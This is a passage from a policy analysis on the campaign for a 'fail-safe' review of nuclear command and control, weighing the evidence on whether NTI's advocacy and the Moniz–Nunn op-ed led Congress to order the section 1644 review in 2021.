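In their February 2026 statement, Browne, Nunn and their colleagues asked the five states to consider supporting fail-safe in a joint statement at that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their co-signatories included a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former Pakistani army chief. Britain had taken over as chair of the five states' meetings in September 2025, so British ministers were well placed to raise the proposal. It is unclear whether the five discussed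 such a statement.

Russia's place in the campaign has shrunk. Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, helped lead a similar appeal in 2023. No Russian was among the conveners in 2026, and the only signatory identified with Russia was an independent researcher whose entry also listed Greece. NTI's list of workshop countries also omits Russia. The campaign therefore now finds Russia the hardest country to reach, though it was Russia's warning system that produced the 1983 false alarm. Among the nuclear-armed states, only the United States is known to have completed a comprehensive review of this kind.

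### Did the campaign produce the law?

Advocates tend to claim credit when a legislature does what they asked. Four questions help to test such a claim: whether the advocacy came before the decision, whether its wording entered the text, whether a legislator credited it, and whether something else explains the result. One answer proves little, but together the answers can make it seem more or less likely that the advocacy had influence.

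The table lists the events for section 1644 in order. The dates of congressional action come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary* (2021).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Nunn and Moniz begin to press for a review |
| 21 July 2021 | Senate committee approves its draft defence bill |
| 23 September 2021 | House passes its own bill |
| 17 November 2021 | Moniz and Nunn's op-ed appears |
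| 7 December 2021 | Negotiators release a compromise, and the House passes it |
| 15 December 2021 | Senate passes the compromise |
| 27 October 2022 | Pentagon announces the review |
| 2024 | Review ends |

The campaign as a whole predates the review in section 1644 by well over a year, but the op-ed appeared only 20 days before negotiators released the final text. They had built that text from the House bill, the Senate committee's draft and amendments that senators had filed. The Center's summary covers selected provisions and omits section 1644, so it does not show which of these the review came from. If the clause was already in the July or September text, the op-ed cannot have been its source.

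The wording is some evidence of a connection. Moniz and Nunn wrote of threats "from the cyber, space and information warfare domains". In section 1644, as quoted by Berghofer, Congress found that new threats had arisen "in the cyber, space, and information warfare domains". Such a close match is unlikely to be chance, but it does not show where the phrase originated. NTI might have supplied it to Congress, Moniz and Nunn might have taken it from a draft of the bill, or both might have used an earlier document.

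The law and the op-ed also both refer to the safety, security and reliability of nuclear systems, but this apparent match is much weaker evidence. The U.S. Code's *Biennial assessment and report on the delivery platforms for nuclear weapons* already required officials to assess all three every even-numbered year. Moniz and Nunn's suggestion that someone certify them at least every two years was therefore also close to an existing duty.

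NTI says it "worked with the U.S. Congress to mandate" the review. This is plausible, given Nunn's history with the committee, but it is the advocate's own account, like Encode's claim about section 1638. NTI's two accounts of the review and Berghofer's paper don't quote any legislator who credits the group. A statement from the member who proposed the clause would be much better evidence.

Congress also had its own reasons to act. In 2017, more than two years before NTI's campaign began, it ordered the Pentagon to look for weaknesses in the supply chain for nuclear command and barred equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, according to the text of the law on CustomsMobile. It separately required yearly checks of nuclear command's defences against cyber attack. In October 2022, Ravich (2022), who chairs a research centre on cyber policy, described three years of congressional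 direction and funding to protect these systems.

In 2021 the House Armed Services Committee was considering another outside review. Its draft would have had the National Academies, which advise the government on science, examine plans for nuclear command through 2030. Defense Daily's *House Defense Authorizers Want DoD and Independent Reviews of NC3 Modernization* reports that the draft cited the age and complexity of the existing systems. Members were evidently willing to seek an outside review without a newspaper article calling for one.

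These other explanations are incomplete, because a review of modernisation plans or cyber defences differs from a search for every way a weapon might be used by mistake. Section 1644 set a task similar to that of Kirkpatrick's committee and revived the kind of independent review that Nunn had supported in the 1990s. NTI therefore probably influenced the form of the review, and perhaps its timing. It is harder to say whether Congress would have ordered some broad examination of nuclear command without the campaign.

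The case that the op-ed influenced the review is weak by comparison. Moniz and Nunn addressed it to President Biden and did not mention the defence bill. It may have made officials more willing to accept a review, but no public evidence shows this. Its requests included a joint centre for sharing warning data with other countries and a way to destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, neither of which the review is known to have produced. The second would give missiles something like the bombers' turning point of 1958, but an enemy who obtained the codes could use them to stop a real retaliation.

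Nobody can yet show that the review made an accidental nuclear war less likely, because its findings are secret and a safeguard that works may have no visible effect. To check whether officials acted on the review, the armed services committees in Congress could require the Pentagon to publish how many recommendations the reviewers made, how many it accepted and how many it has carried out, with the recommendations themselves in a classified annex.
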